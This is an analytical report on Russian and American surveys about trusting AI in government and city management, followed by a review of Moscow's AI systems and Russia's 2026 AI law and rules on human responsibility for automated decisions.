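Americans were twice as likely as Russians to be concerned about AI and half as likely to be excited about it, yet almost the same share in each country would keep it out of government. General feelings about AI therefore seem to have little influence on whether people would accept it there. Concern about AI was reported by 25% of the Russian respondents, and at least another 34% were not concerned but still allowed it no place in governing the country. Among Americans, at least 10% held that combination of views.

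Only 59% of VCIOM's respondents rejected AI in governing the country, against 77% who rejected it for a city, although a country is a much bigger responsibility. VCIOM's phrase for governing the country, *upravlenie stranoi*, uses the same noun as the city question, but the verbs probably explain the difference. "Entrusting" a city to AI sounds like handing over the job, whereas VCIOM's respondents could allow AI some place in government and leave every decision to ministers. Someone who would let AI check the budget but not adopt it could be among the 77% but not the 59%. The 18-point gap might consist mainly of people who would accept AI as an adviser in government but not as a decision-maker, although two surveys with different samples and subjects cannot establish how many such people there are.

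The 59% is also compatible with the 82% who accept AI "only as a helper", because people who want AI to do no more than help can still want to keep it out of some areas altogether. Two thirds of the telephone respondents wanted AI only in certain areas, and most Russian internet users apparently would not include governing the country.

The answers about speeches suggest that politics is a special case. A candidate can read what AI has written, change it and decide whether to deliver it, so the AI is only an adviser. A bad speech also does less harm than a bad treatment plan. Even so, 68% of the Russians would think worse of the candidate, while only 44% would think worse of the treatment plan. If fear of errors explained these answers, the treatment plan would have the higher figure. Voters may feel that a politician who uses a speech written by AI is hiding something, or that speaking for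 oneself is part of the job.

The two surveys were taken almost a year apart, and American habits changed in the meantime. InternetUA's *Довіри мало. Лише 16% американців вважають, що ШІ принесе користь суспільству* (2026) reports a newer Pew survey in which the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% to 50% in a year. But only 4% used them almost constantly, so the time between the surveys probably doesn't explain why the Russian figure is so much higher. Only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society.

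VCIOM chose a title that favours Russia, and Аргументы недели wrote in its headline that Russians fear AI less than Americans do. The state funds VCIOM and presumably welcomes a flattering comparison with the United States. The title exaggerates, though, since only 21% of the Russian respondents are excited by AI and more than half consider its risks high.

### Small tasks and large decisions

The stakes can matter as much as AI's role. *Опрос: меньше 10% россиян готовы доверять важные финансовые решения ИИ* (Кашеварова, 2026) describes a VCIOM survey on money that the business outlet РБК reported in November. Only 9% were ready to turn to AI for important financial decisions, such as buying or renting a home, repaying a loan early or investing, while 15% would let it handle regular operations such as paying bills and topping up savings, and 23% would use it to choose banking products. So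 some people may let AI make small payments but not even consult it about a mortgage. They might likewise let it control a city's traffic lights but not want its opinion on closing a hospital.

In the same survey, 67% thought they manage their own money better than a neural network would. The city question requires people to imagine an AI that does a far more complicated job better than a person. Many of the 67% would find that hard to believe, though some may think their mayor is much less capable than they are.

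Russians reject automation even more strongly for private messages than for mortgages, although much less money is involved. In the October survey by Odnoklassniki and Nauka Mail, fewer than 1% accepted fully automatic replies in a person's name. Respondents worried most about fraud and impersonation (21%), false information (19%) and fake photos and videos (17%), Lenta.ru reported. People use AI to do several of these things to each other, and a more accurate model would not prevent that. The other October survey by Mail's services, which Вечерняя Москва covered, had a similar result for contact with family and friends. Both surveys are useful to VK, which needs to know which AI functions its users would tolerate. For instance, about 20% of the Odnoklassniki and Nauka Mail respondents would consider an AI avatar for their profile.

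Sociologists at ITMO University's Centre for e-Government Technologies found the same selective attitude in St Petersburg, where they surveyed residents in spring 2026 and compared the answers with online discussions of AI. CNews reported that 98% of residents know about AI and more than half use it at least once a week. They trust it in everyday life but are cautious about it in medicine and public administration. The centre works on digital government and has some reason to want residents to accept such technology, so their caution about public administration is not the result it would have hoped for.

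### Surveys that found high trust

Ozon's July survey found much more trust. РИА Новости reported that of 1,500 people aged 18 to 55, 12% trusted AI fully and 49% "rather" trusted it. Full trust was most common among people aged 18 to 24, and complete distrust among those over 45. Since Ozon surveyed nobody over 55, it probably missed some of the most sceptical Russians.

Respondents probably had their own uses of AI in mind. About half used it to generate content or translate texts, and 45% used it to look for products. Ozon sells products and develops generative AI, so it benefits if shoppers trust AI recommendations. But in the same article that reported majority trust, Andrei Dyadyunov, Ozon's head of generative AI development, recommended using AI as an adviser, treating its recommendations as help in making a decision rather than as unconditional truth.

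Faves Communications, a communications agency, asked 1,509 internet users in October about AI answers in search engines. Trust had risen from 43% in 2025 to 68%, CNews reported. The 68% includes 35% who rely on the answers when they come with links to authoritative sources, 22% who trust them because AI analyses a large amount of data, and 11% who believe that neural networks are unbiased and cannot lie. A further 19% trust the answers only partly, 10% do not trust them because they do not want to fall under AI's influence, and 3% believe they are all paid for.

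So about half of the 68% trust the answers because of the publications behind them. This group grew from 18% to 35% in a year, accounting for 17 of the 25 percentage points by which trust rose. The agency's founder, Yulia Tsareva, concluded that businesses should try to appear in reputable media. Communications agencies like Faves typically help clients do that, so Faves gains from the finding.

Surveys about the future of AI also had positive results. Карпенко reported in July that 64% of Russian internet users surveyed by VCIOM expected AI to bring them personally more benefit than harm over the next three to five years, while 19% expected more harm. The report's headline said that Russians support the development of AI, but VCIOM had asked what people expected. The same month, *Отношение к ИИ* (Нечаев, 2026), an article in the weekly Аргументы и факты, reported that a Sber laboratory's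 six years of monitoring had found that more than 80% of Russians support AI's development. In another Sber study, about four fifths did not want AI to decide important matters.

### The wordings side by side

The table lists results from most to least favourable. Where a pollster published only the share who refused, the figure covers everyone else, including the undecided.

| Survey | Reported by | What respondents accepted or expected | Share |
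|---|---|---|---|
| Sber laboratory | Нечаев | The development of AI | Over 80% |
| Faves Communications | CNews | AI answers in search engines as trustworthy | 68% |
| VCIOM, late July | Карпенко | More personal benefit than harm from AI | 64% |
| Ozon | РИА Новости | AI as something they trust fully or rather trust | 61% |
| VCIOM, June | VCIOM | Did not rule out a place for AI in governing the country | 41% |
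| Kino Mail and Start | Life.ru | Did not refuse to entrust a city to an AI that outperforms a person | 23% |
| VCIOM, November | Кашеварова | AI handling regular payments and savings | 15% |
| VCIOM, November | Кашеварова | Turning to AI for important financial decisions | 9% |
| VCIOM, early July | VCIOM | AI as able to decide ethically today | 6% |
| Sber and Rambler&Co | В городе N | Independent AI decisions on important matters, after a reliability check | 2% |
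| Odnoklassniki and Nauka Mail | Lenta.ru | Fully automatic replies in a person's name | Under 1% |

Differences between the samples cannot produce a range this wide. Most of the surveys reached internet users, and all took place in the same year. Opt-in samples can be wrong by several points, sometimes by more than ten, but Ozon's 61% and the 2% in the Sber and Rambler&Co survey are 59 points apart.

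The pollsters asked about different kinds of trust. People can check a search answer against its link and other sources and ignore it if it looks wrong, but when they trust AI with a decision, they accept the result without being able to do so. Someone who uses a chatbot every day to compare washing machines can therefore truthfully tell Ozon that they rather trust AI and tell Sber that it should never decide on their treatment. If Ozon's 61% and Sber's 80% both held for the same population, at least 41% of people would give both answers.

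The answer options add to the effect. Ozon's scale counted people with mild confidence as trusting, and answering "rather trust" did not commit them to anything. Sber's 2% had to choose independent decisions over two more cautious arrangements. Without falsifying any answers, a pollster can usually get a reassuring headline by asking a general question about trust in AI, or an alarming one by asking about an AI that takes over. The alarming headline is useful for promoting a comedy about an AI takeover.

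## Russian surveys on AI in public administration

In August 2021 the Higher School of Economics asked Russians about AI in routine state business such as taxes, and 85% wanted people to make the final decisions. In spring 2026 a study in St Petersburg found that more than half of residents distrusted AI in government bodies. Kino Mail and Start asked people to suppose that AI would do better than a person, which neither of these studies did.

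### The Higher School of Economics survey of 2021

HSE University's centre for the study of civil society surveyed 2,007 adults in 43 regions. The question, quoted here from the university's English translation, was whether "a person or an artificial intelligence system" should "make the final decision on civil issues" in the future. The examples were "specialists or systems working on public service and tax websites" and "automatic grading systems in a student's digital profile".

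The question about the city doesn't specify AI's role, while the words "final decision" specify the role of decision-maker. Someone who wanted AI to prepare a decision and an official to approve it would have answered "a person", so the 85% includes people who accept AI as an adviser. This figure is close to the 82% in VCIOM's July 2026 ethics survey who wanted AI only as a helper.

The examples are minor compared with running a city. Calculating a tax bill mostly means applying fixed rules, which computers do well, yet most respondents still wanted a person to make the final decision. They may have been thinking of cases where the rules produce a wrong result. The question also contrasted AI with "specialists", a word that suggests competence and may have made the human option more attractive.

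Young people and people with high incomes leaned more towards technology, but HSE University gives no figures for either group. At most 15% of the whole sample chose AI, so AI probably did not have a majority even among young people.

The survey took place more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Around that time only a third of Russians could explain what AI was, according to a later VCIOM report described in TASS's *Poll reveals majority of Russians use AI in their daily lives*. By the time of that report, 63% were using it. Many respondents in 2021 were therefore comparing a person with something they could not describe, and some probably chose the familiar option. They also had little or no experience of chatbots that invent facts.

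### Opinion in St Petersburg in 2026

*Ethics of Applying AI Technologies in Public Administration* (Tyurina and Lyashko, 2026) reports a survey of 629 adult residents of St Petersburg. Tyurina and Lyashko work at the city's branch of the Russian presidential academy, which trains civil servants, and the state commissioned their research. Their survey is separate from the one ITMO University ran in the city that spring.

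Interviewers questioned people face to face in March and April 2026, filling quotas so that the sample had the right share of men and women in each age group. The article gives a margin of error of 4 percentage points, which doesn't cover any bias in whom the interviewers chose to approach. Face-to-face interviews do reach people who would never answer an online poll.

The main question was how far people trusted the use of AI in government bodies:

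| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it fully | 4.6% |
| Rather trust it | 31.6% |
| Rather distrust it | 32.0% |
| Do not trust it at all | 21.3% |
| Hard to say | 10.5% |

Of the respondents, 36.2% trusted AI in government and 53.3% distrusted it. A slightly larger share, 57.0%, did not support expanding its use, so at least 3.7% did not support expansion even though they did not distrust AI in government. The level of trust is similar to a national VCIOM result that Tyurina and Lyashko cite, in which 37% viewed AI in public administration positively.

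When asked what AI in government should achieve first, 40.4% of respondents chose a better quality of life for citizens, 26.1% more efficient administration and 24.8% faster handling of requests and decisions. Tyurina and Lyashko conclude that residents care more about their own lives than about how officials work. The options overlap, however, because getting a permit faster, for example, also slightly improves a resident's life.

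The article does not report which tasks residents would hand over to AI. It gives one level of trust for government bodies as a whole, so the answers are ambiguous in the same way as those about city management.

### Responsibility, transparency and biased data

The roughly 335 respondents who distrusted AI in government could give several reasons. The most common was unclear responsibility for what AI does (52.8%), followed by the risk of wrong decisions (44.5%), the impossibility of understanding how AI works (39.4%), threats to confidentiality (34.9%) and possible abuse (34.6%). The article's conclusion gives slightly different figures for the first two, 50.4% and 45.3%. Responsibility therefore led by either eight points or five, a small gap in a group of this size. In the VCIOM survey that Tyurina and Lyashko cite, the two concerns were almost level, with 57% naming the lack of anyone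 responsible and 58% wrong decisions.

Concerns about responsibility, such as VCIOM expert Oleg Mavrin's, would apply even to an AI that outperforms people. Tyurina and Lyashko suggest that legislation assigning responsibility might solve this problem. A law could make a city pay compensation when its software wrongly refuses a benefit, but it would be harder to ensure that someone can explain the refusal to residents.

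Opponents of replacing officials with AI put the same objection more bluntly in a recent poll, asking "Who to jail for fatal mistakes?", according to UNITED24 Media's *Most Russians Want AI to Replace Corrupt Government Officials, Poll Finds*. www1.ru's *Russians Don't Want AI to Govern the State* (2025), a report on a VCIOM survey of 1,600 adults, lists wrong decisions without accountability among the reasons for distrust. In that survey, 52% trusted AI in general, well above the share who trusted it in government in St Petersburg.

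Everyone in the St Petersburg sample could also name the ethical risks they considered most significant. The most common answers were breaches of confidentiality and the transfer of data to third parties, at 43.1% each. Opaque algorithms and excessive control over the population each got 38.2%.

Biased data worried residents much less. Tyurina and Lyashko count it among the main threats because a system that learns from skewed records can treat some groups unfairly. Only 18.1% of respondents, however, named discrimination against particular groups. People may rarely notice this harm, since someone wrongly refused a payment sees only their own refusal, not the pattern across thousands of applicants. Some of those who feared wrong decisions may also have had biased data in mind.

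The survey then asked what should be mandatory when government bodies use AI:

| Condition | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Protection of personal data | 92.0% |
| Independent oversight of the algorithms | 87.6% |
| The possibility of appealing against AI decisions | 87.4% |
| Human participation in decisions | 87.1% |
| Openness of decisions | 83.4% |
| An ethical code for officials who use AI | 77.1% |
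| Public discussion of its use | 76.9% |
| Training for officials | 72.9% |
| Only Russian software | 59.7% |

The high percentages are not surprising, because safeguards are easy to support when a question doesn't mention their drawbacks. But comparing the answers on human participation and trust shows that most people who trusted AI in government would not let it decide alone. While 36.2% of the sample trusted it, only 12.9% did not consider human participation mandatory. At least 23.3% therefore trusted AI and also wanted a person involved, which is almost two thirds of those who trusted it. However, "participation" could mean anything from examining each case to signing a list at the end of the day.

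### Polls on replacing officials and deputies

The recruitment site SuperJob got a very different result in May 2026. It found that 55% of working Russians supported replacing state officials with AI algorithms and 45% opposed it. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media took these figures from The Moscow Times. Supporters argued that algorithms are unbiased, do not get tired and cannot be corrupt. Support was higher among men (61%) than women (49%), and reached 68% among people earning over 150,000 roubles a month.

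In the same month, 59% of the Russian internet users in VCIOM's comparison with the United States said AI should have no place in governing the country. If this result and SuperJob's both held for the same population, at least 14% of people would both replace officials with AI and keep AI out of government. VCIOM's figure is probably the better guide to public opinion, because VCIOM recruited its panel at random and SuperJob's covers only working people. The questions also compare AI with different people, and someone asked about officials may think of queues, lost documents and bribes.

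Paul Saunders of the Center for the National Interest, a Washington think tank, regards the 55% as more a protest against the political system than enthusiasm for rule by machines. The think tank's *Who Russians Really Want in Charge* summarises this argument and adds that the poll has disappeared from SuperJob's site, where its address now leads to a survey about office pranks on April Fools' Day. Saunders suspects censorship, though a faulty link would have the same effect. His view of the result as a protest is plausible, but the reported figures cannot confirm it, since respondents who supported AI in SuperJob's poll also praised the technology.

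SuperJob had asked a similar question in June 2021, two months before the Higher School of Economics ran its survey. Of 1,600 adults, 53% approved of replacing members of parliament with AI, according to ForkLog's *Over half of Russians back replacing deputies with artificial intelligence* (2021). If that 53% and the school's 85% both held nationwide, at least 38% of Russians approved of replacing deputies with AI but wanted a person to make the final decision on their taxes. Many people were probably expressing a low opinion of deputies in one survey and a preference for human specialists in the other, rather than a worked-out theory of government.

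In SuperJob's 2021 poll, support was highest among the young, with 62% of those under 24 in favour. In its 2026 poll, support rose with age and reached 63% among people over 45. The two polls concerned different jobs, so this doesn't prove that older Russians changed their minds. They may simply have had more dealings with officials.

The 2026 poll also asked about parliament, and 54% supported partly replacing deputies with AI that would analyse voters' requests. This is much closer to the adviser role than to full replacement, but it received almost the same support as full replacement did in 2021.

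Anton Gorelkin, a member of parliament, told journalists in 2021 that algorithms can make decisions but cannot represent anyone. His objection is about legitimacy, meaning whether people accept that a decision-maker has the right to decide, so it would apply even to an AI that wrote excellent laws. Opponents in the poll gave other reasons, including opaque decisions, possible fraud and a "machine uprising".

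Russian officials also disagree. The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, suggested in spring 2025 that AI could replace half of officials, though not doctors or teachers (The Moscow Times, *Senior Russian Lawmaker Rejects Idea of AI Deputies*, 2025). The speaker of parliament, Vyacheslav Volodin, responded to such ideas by saying that AI has no conscience and should not make decisions that require one. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, said in 2023 that AI could end bribery in public administration, but he thought fully automated government was unrealistic.

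Pollsters have asked less about AI in courts. The agency Grechka Media surveyed 1,300 people in 17 regions in October 2023 and found that they trusted AI less in justice than in domestic matters, according to www1.ru (2023). Half trusted it to help at home, and 32% did not trust it or its decisions at all.

### Comparison with the 77%

The surveys produced very different levels of opposition to AI:

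| Survey | Date | What respondents opposed or distrusted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher School of Economics | August 2021 | AI making the final decision on civil issues | 85% |
| Kino Mail and Start | Published November 2026 | Entrusting a city to AI, even if it did better | 77% |
| VCIOM | May 2026 | Any place for AI in governing the country | 59% |
| Tyurina and Lyashko | March–April 2026 | Expanding AI in government bodies | 57% |
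| Tyurina and Lyashko | March–April 2026 | AI in government bodies | 53% |
| SuperJob | June 2021 | Replacing deputies with AI | 47% |
| SuperJob | May 2026 | Replacing officials with AI | 45% |

The role each question gave AI explains part of this range. Opposition was higher when a question suggested that AI would make decisions than when it only mentioned AI in government. But SuperJob found the least opposition, even though it asked about replacing officials, which would also mean taking over their decisions. The human alternative probably matters as much as AI's role. Opposition was highest when the Higher School of Economics compared AI with "specialists", lower when Kino Mail and Start compared it with "a person", and lowest when SuperJob compared it with deputies and officials. The samples also differed, so this pattern is only suggestive, but it supports the idea that fewer people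 would have refused if Kino Mail and Start had asked about replacing a corrupt mayor, as in «ИИнга».

Attitudes may have changed over the five years even though the 85% and the 77% are fairly close. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experience with chatbots had reduced the share who want a person to make the final decision on civil issues from 85% to 65%. If asking about a whole city raised refusal by 20 points, and the promise of better performance lowered it by 8, the result would be 77%. The change in wording would then have hidden most of the change in opinion. It is also possible that the eight-point fall does not reflect any change in opinion. To find out, the Higher School of Economics would have to repeat its question with a similar sample.

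The two results show that large majorities preferred people to AI both before and after chatbots became common, for small administrative decisions as well as for running a whole city. Bad experiences with chatbots may have strengthened this preference since 2021, but they did not create it.

Russians object to AI in some personal matters more often than in government. *Love, Faith, and Power* (www1.ru, 2026) reports that 77% of VCIOM's respondents in May 2026 rejected AI in matters of love and 73% rejected its advice on faith, compared with 59% who rejected it in governing the country. When VCIOM asked about love separately, opposition was thus as high as Kino Mail and Start found to an AI running a city, and three times the 25% in their survey who named the choice of a partner.

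## What AI does in the running of Russian cities

On 26 November 2026, nine days after Life.ru reported the survey, Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, told President Putin that the city uses 960 "AI agents". Мамров (2026) writes in the Vesti report *Мэр Москвы рассказал лидерам РФ и Казахстана о внедрении технологий ИИ* that they work in every field from health care and transport to construction and security.

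An AI agent is usually a program that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision, for example by looking up a file, filling in a form and sending it. Moscow may use the term more loosely. Kommersant's *Собянин рассказал Путину об ИИ-сервисах для управления мегаполисом* (2026) reports more than 960 AI agents in the city's "digital processes". Earlier that month, the television channel Москва 24 put the number of city projects with AI at over 130, in *Искусственный интеллект меняет привычную работу городских служб Москвы* (2026). The figures can both be right if projects average about seven agents each. Neither figure measures how much power the agents have, since one that books doctors' appointments counts the same as one that helps the police find a suspect.

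### Traffic lights and driverless vehicles

The simplest traffic lights follow a timetable. Adaptive ones use detectors or cameras to count the vehicles on each approach, and a program lengthens or shortens the green phases accordingly. Nobody approves each change, because the traffic would have changed before they could do so. Engineers set limits in advance, such as the minimum time pedestrians get to cross.

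People still do much of this work in Moscow. Specialists at the city's traffic management centre changed the operating modes of traffic lights more than 1,600 times in 2026, mainly to redirect vehicles after accidents and jams, according to Агентство «Москва»'s *ЦОДД установил и модернизировал светофоры по 169 адресам в Москве* (2026). This city news agency mostly passes on announcements from the mayor's office and city departments. The centre also installed new lights at 21 addresses and upgraded those at 148. It gave priority to accident sites and to streets near schools, hospitals and public transport stops, and considered residents' requests.

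Sobyanin has also announced a pilot project in which AI will manage traffic across a whole residential district, Tushino. He called it the first of its kind in the world, according to Kalak's *Traffic in Moscow will be regulated by AI*. That is doubtful, since Alibaba's City Brain was already adjusting traffic lights in a district of Hangzhou, China, in the 2010s. Controlling a district is harder than controlling a junction because a longer green phase on one street can cause a jam on the next, so the program needs a forecast of where vehicles will go. *О применении технологий предиктивного управления в интеллектуальных транспортных системах* (Жанказиев and Анохин, 2026) reviews machine learning methods for this kind of predictive control.

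In *Технологии искусственного интеллекта в развитии транспортного комплекса столичного мегаполиса*, Кизлык and Халиков (2025), two postgraduates at the Moscow government's university, list cybersecurity, personal data protection and a balance between automation and human control among the conditions for further progress. That balance has already shifted toward automation in vehicles, where a driverless tram has to brake for a child without waiting for human approval. The city planned to add 11 driverless trams in 2026, for a total of 15, according to the city government's site, Mos.ru. A driverless metro train was to continue its tests without passengers and start carrying them in 2027.

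### Cameras on the roads and in the streets

Cameras on Moscow's ring road, on its newer expressways and in tunnels send video to a program that looks for incidents, such as a car standing in a traffic lane, and alerts the services that deal with them. Sobyanin said the cameras helped to record more than 2.3 million incidents in 2025, Агентство «Москва» reported. That is about 6,300 a day.

If operators spent a minute checking each alert, the work would take 105 hours a day, or 13 people working eight-hour shifts. A city of Moscow's size could easily afford that. The mayor's message doesn't mention such checks or give the number of false alarms, so many of the 2.3 million alerts could be false.

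Face recognition software converts each face in a camera's picture into a list of numbers and compares it with lists made from photographs of wanted people. If two lists are similar enough, the police receive an alert, and an officer decides whether to stop the person. Sobyanin said the system had helped the police detain more than 18,600 people on the federal wanted list since 2021 and find over 2,300 missing people.

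The detentions come to roughly nine a day. This figure includes only correct matches, and even a very accurate system could produce many false ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system checks 5 million faces a day and wrongly matches one in a million. The police would then get five false alerts and nine correct ones a day, so more than a third of alerts would concern the wrong person. With one error in 100,000, there would be 50 false alerts a day, about 85% of the total. An officer who checks documents before making an arrest would catch most of these errors, but the people stopped would still lose time and might be badly frightened.

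A correct match can do harm too, depending on who is on the list. In 2019 Nikolai Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police identified and arrested him, apparently using face recognition, and a court fined him for failing to give notice of a demonstration. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression.

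### Complaints and telephone calls

Muscovites report potholes, broken lamps and overflowing bins on the portal «Наш город» ("Our City"). The city is testing a neural network that sorts these reports, according to the Moskva news agency. A resident uploads up to five photographs of one fault. The program identifies the object, such as a road surface, a traffic light or a rubbish collection point, and looks for cracks, damage or poor upkeep. It then offers a short list of topics, and the resident picks one and sends the report.

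The program recognises faults from almost 40 topics, and residents had used it nearly 50,000 times. If it finds no suitable topic, they can choose one by hand. They can also continue without a photograph, as they must when reporting a smell from a basement. A wrong suggestion does little damage if residents read the list, but if they accept the suggestion without reading, their complaint may go to the wrong department.

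AI works more independently on the city's telephone lines. A voice assistant answers on 16 hotlines and handles 3 million enquiries a month, according to Агентство «Москва». Callers use it to submit meter readings, book a doctor's appointment, report a housing problem or ask how to get a service or a document. On the busiest lines the assistant uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It completes routine requests itself and passes unfamiliar ones to an operator.

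Агентство «Москва» reported that more than half of enquiries to the city's contact centre no longer involve an operator, and that its roughly 3,000 operators each take around a hundred calls a day. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 3 million. If 3 million is more than half of the total, the operators take fewer than 3 million calls a month, or under 1,000 each, which is less than ten days' work at a hundred calls a day. Perhaps many work part-time, or the city counts calls and enquiries differently.

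The head of the centre, Andrei Savitsky, insists that the technology does not replace people, which is partly true. The operators' database covers almost 18,000 topics and the assistant's about 1,000, so people still handle most of the unusual questions. But the assistant has already replaced operators for simple questions. If it wrongly told a large family that they did not qualify for a benefit, they might never apply.

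### Draft replies, medical scans and the digital twin

When the voice assistant passes an unfamiliar question to an operator, it also suggests possible answers and stores the one that fits. Similarly, other software drafts replies to residents' letters for an official to correct and sign. This can save the official a lot of time, but the official may stop reading carefully after a few hundred good drafts.

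The federal government also uses AI for its own staff work. In October CNews reported Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko as saying that AI had improved the efficiency of government staff by a double-digit percentage, by which he meant faster work and less labour. Neither shows whether the documents were any better or the replies correct.

Sobyanin said that AI had helped Moscow's doctors find 100,000 people at high risk of a heart attack or stroke, so that treatment could start early. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin told a government meeting that AI plays some part in nearly a quarter of chest X-rays and CT scans in Russia, and that a doctor always gives the final conclusion, Агентство «Москва» reported. In July, 82% of VCIOM's respondents preferred this arrangement.

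Sobyanin's favourite system is the city's digital twin, a virtual copy of Moscow that combines data on health care, education, transport, construction and security. It is based on photogrammetry, which calculates the shape and position of buildings from overlapping photographs. AI builds the 3D models, removes unwanted objects and sharpens the images. Officials can compare a building project's progress with the original plan, or estimate the effects of new housing before anyone builds it.

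Мамров reports that the twin helps the city take more than 2,000 management decisions a year, about eight every working day. The AI in it mostly draws the map, and people decide what to build. But what the map leaves out influences those decisions. If the model contains traffic speeds but not how often old people use a bench, planners will notice the harm from a slower road sooner than the loss of the bench.

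### Where a person has to approve

With the report's distinction between adviser and decision-maker, the Moscow systems divide as follows:

| Use | What AI produces | Who acts on it | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive traffic lights | Length of the green phase | The lights change automatically | Decision-maker |
| Driverless trams | Speed and braking | The tram responds automatically | Decision-maker |
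| Routine telephone enquiries | An answer or a booking | The caller receives it directly | Decision-maker |
| Unfamiliar enquiries | Suggested answers | An operator chooses one | Adviser |
| Photographs of faults | A short list of topics | The resident chooses one | Adviser |
| Road cameras | An alert | Road and emergency services respond | Mostly adviser |
| Face recognition | A possible match | A police officer stops the person | Adviser |
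| Medical scans | Signs of possible disease | A doctor makes the diagnosis | Adviser |
| Digital twin | Models of the city and its projects | Officials decide | Adviser |

AI already makes some decisions in Moscow, but mainly small or very fast ones. The most serious consequence in the table, arrest, comes from a system in which AI only advises. A system that requires human approval can therefore still do harm, especially when the person approving can detain people.

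### Federal rules in late 2026

The government's first draft of an AI law, published in March 2026, covered the whole cycle of developing and using AI systems, according to *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026), a law firm's guide. The version Putin signed in July is much narrower and applies to large foundation models, which are general-purpose programs with at least a billion parameters (numerical settings).

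Russia's main AI law does not cover computer vision or specialised systems, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Moscow, that probably excludes the road cameras, face recognition and most traffic lights, but the language models on the telephone lines could be large enough to be covered. The law mostly leaves out the uses of AI that have the greatest physical effect on residents.

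Parliament also removed the rules on liability, the issue that most worried the distrustful residents in the St Petersburg survey. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) notes that the earlier draft had divided responsibility in detail between those involved.

Much of the law concerns who makes the models. It creates two categories of model, sovereign and national, for Russian-controlled developers who process data inside the country. A sovereign model has to be Russian at every stage of development, while a national one may use open-source components, including foreign ones. Both must comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reported that the government can decide where state information systems may use only such models. These rules can keep foreign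 companies out of a city's computer systems, but a Russian model can also unfairly refuse someone a benefit.

The law came into force on 1 September 2026. The provisions on sovereign and national models take effect on 1 March 2027, and Denuo writes that existing systems have until September 2032 to adapt.

An older law comes closer to requiring a human decision. Article 16 of Russia's 2006 law on personal data forbids decisions that have legal consequences for someone and rest solely on automated processing of that person's data, unless the person agrees in writing or a federal law permits it. Without one of those exceptions, a city could not let a program refuse someone benefits by itself. The article would not stop a program from choosing a tram route, because that decision does not depend on any one person's data.

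On 20 November Vladimir Kochetkov, a department head at the Justice Ministry, reminded government lawyers that officials are legally responsible for their decisions, including those they make with AI. He added that people have the decisive role in legally significant decisions, according to *Чиновники отвечают за принятые с помощью ИИ решения* (2026), a report by the legal news agency РАПСИ. He also expected each lawyer to become a sort of small boss of AI agents. That would make their responsibility harder to meet, because a lawyer who supervises ten agents produces more documents and has less time for each, but is still responsible for all of them.

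Other officials and legal scholars want clearer rules. In August the senator Artem Sheikin argued in *Искусственный интеллект в госуправлении* (2026), a column for the parliamentary newspaper, that AI in government needs common standards instead of disconnected experiments. The standards would cover where agencies may use AI, what data it needs, how they measure its results and who is responsible. He also wrote that AI must not replace officials in decisions on citizens' rights.

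Taliya Khabrieva, who heads the government's institute of legislation, proposed three rules for the government's use of AI. Officials would keep every decision that requires discretion. The law would presume that an agency is responsible for automated decisions within its remit. Citizens could demand that a person consider their case. Куликов (2026), in *Правоведы предложили закрепить три правила применения ИИ властью*, gives the example of a robot that fines someone for crossing the road in the wrong place.

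Discretion means choosing between several lawful options, so Khabrieva's first rule would let a program make decisions that follow automatically from the facts. Those decisions are hard to identify. For example, someone who crossed the road outside the markings broke the rule, but an official might let them off if they were running to help an injured child. The right to a human review would help in such cases if people know about it and have time to use it.

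Khabrieva's rules are a proposal, and the government's national plan for introducing AI was still a draft when Mishustin discussed it in late November. Russia then had a general principle that officials answer for their decisions and a partial ban on fully automated decisions, but no detailed code for a city that wanted to hand more of its work to AI.

### What residents want from a technological city

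VCIOM published its online survey on technology in cities on 31 August 2026. If it used the same randomly recruited panel as in May, the respondents represent internet users much better than visitors to a film site would.

Respondents largely agreed on what a technological city is:

| Description of a technological city | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Automated systems deal with problems such as traffic jams, rubbish and street lighting | 95% |
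| Residents can settle routine matters with a few taps on a smartphone | 90% |
| The city tests and introduces driverless transport, delivery robots, smart traffic lights and similar technology | 89% |

These answers describe what people think a technological city is like, so they are weaker evidence of what people want for their own city. A person could agree that delivery robots belong in a technological city without wanting them on their own street. The third description also combines several technologies, so the 89% doesn't measure how many people would welcome smart traffic lights alone.

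In answer to a separate question, 90% of respondents told VCIOM it was important that their own city be modern and technological. Only 56% called it modern today, and 37% called it technological. At least 53% therefore want a technological city but do not think they live in one. These answers measure residents' impressions of their cities.

Almost all respondents (92%) thought that advanced technology should spread evenly across the country's cities. That will be difficult, because much of Moscow's AI makes sense only on a large scale. The voice assistant in Moscow, a city of about 13 million, handles 3 million enquiries a month. At the same rate, a city of 100,000 would have about 23,000 a month, or 770 a day, which eight operators could answer. Such a city would save little by developing its own assistant and might not have enough calls to improve it. It could buy a finished system or share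 one with its region, and Sheikin's proposal for agencies to exchange experience would help with that.

A smaller city might also depend more on each system it buys. Moscow has an IT department and a traffic centre whose specialists can correct the software. In a town with one programmer, like Yura in «ИИнга», officials may have no one who can tell them when a recommendation is wrong.

### Smart traffic lights and an AI city manager

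If VCIOM's 90% and Kino Mail's 77% both applied to the same population, at least 67% of people would want a technological city but refuse to let AI manage it. These two views are compatible if managing a city is a different kind of work from running its equipment.

The difference depends partly on who sets the AI's goal. An adaptive traffic light acts on its own all day, but it doesn't choose what it is meant to achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a longer green phase would save 10 seconds for each of 2,000 drivers an hour and make each of 300 pedestrians wait 40 seconds longer. The drivers would save 20,000 seconds in total and the pedestrians would lose 12,000, so a program set to reduce total waiting time would make the change. If the city counted each second of a pedestrian's wait double, their extra wait would count as 24,000 seconds, and the program would leave the light as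 it is.

The calculation is a service that a computer can perform better than a person, but deciding how much a pedestrian's time is worth is an exercise of authority, and counting vehicles can't settle it. The same division is implicit in the July law, which defines large models as programs that pursue objectives set by a person. An AI city manager would presumably choose many of those objectives itself, divide the budget and give orders to officials.

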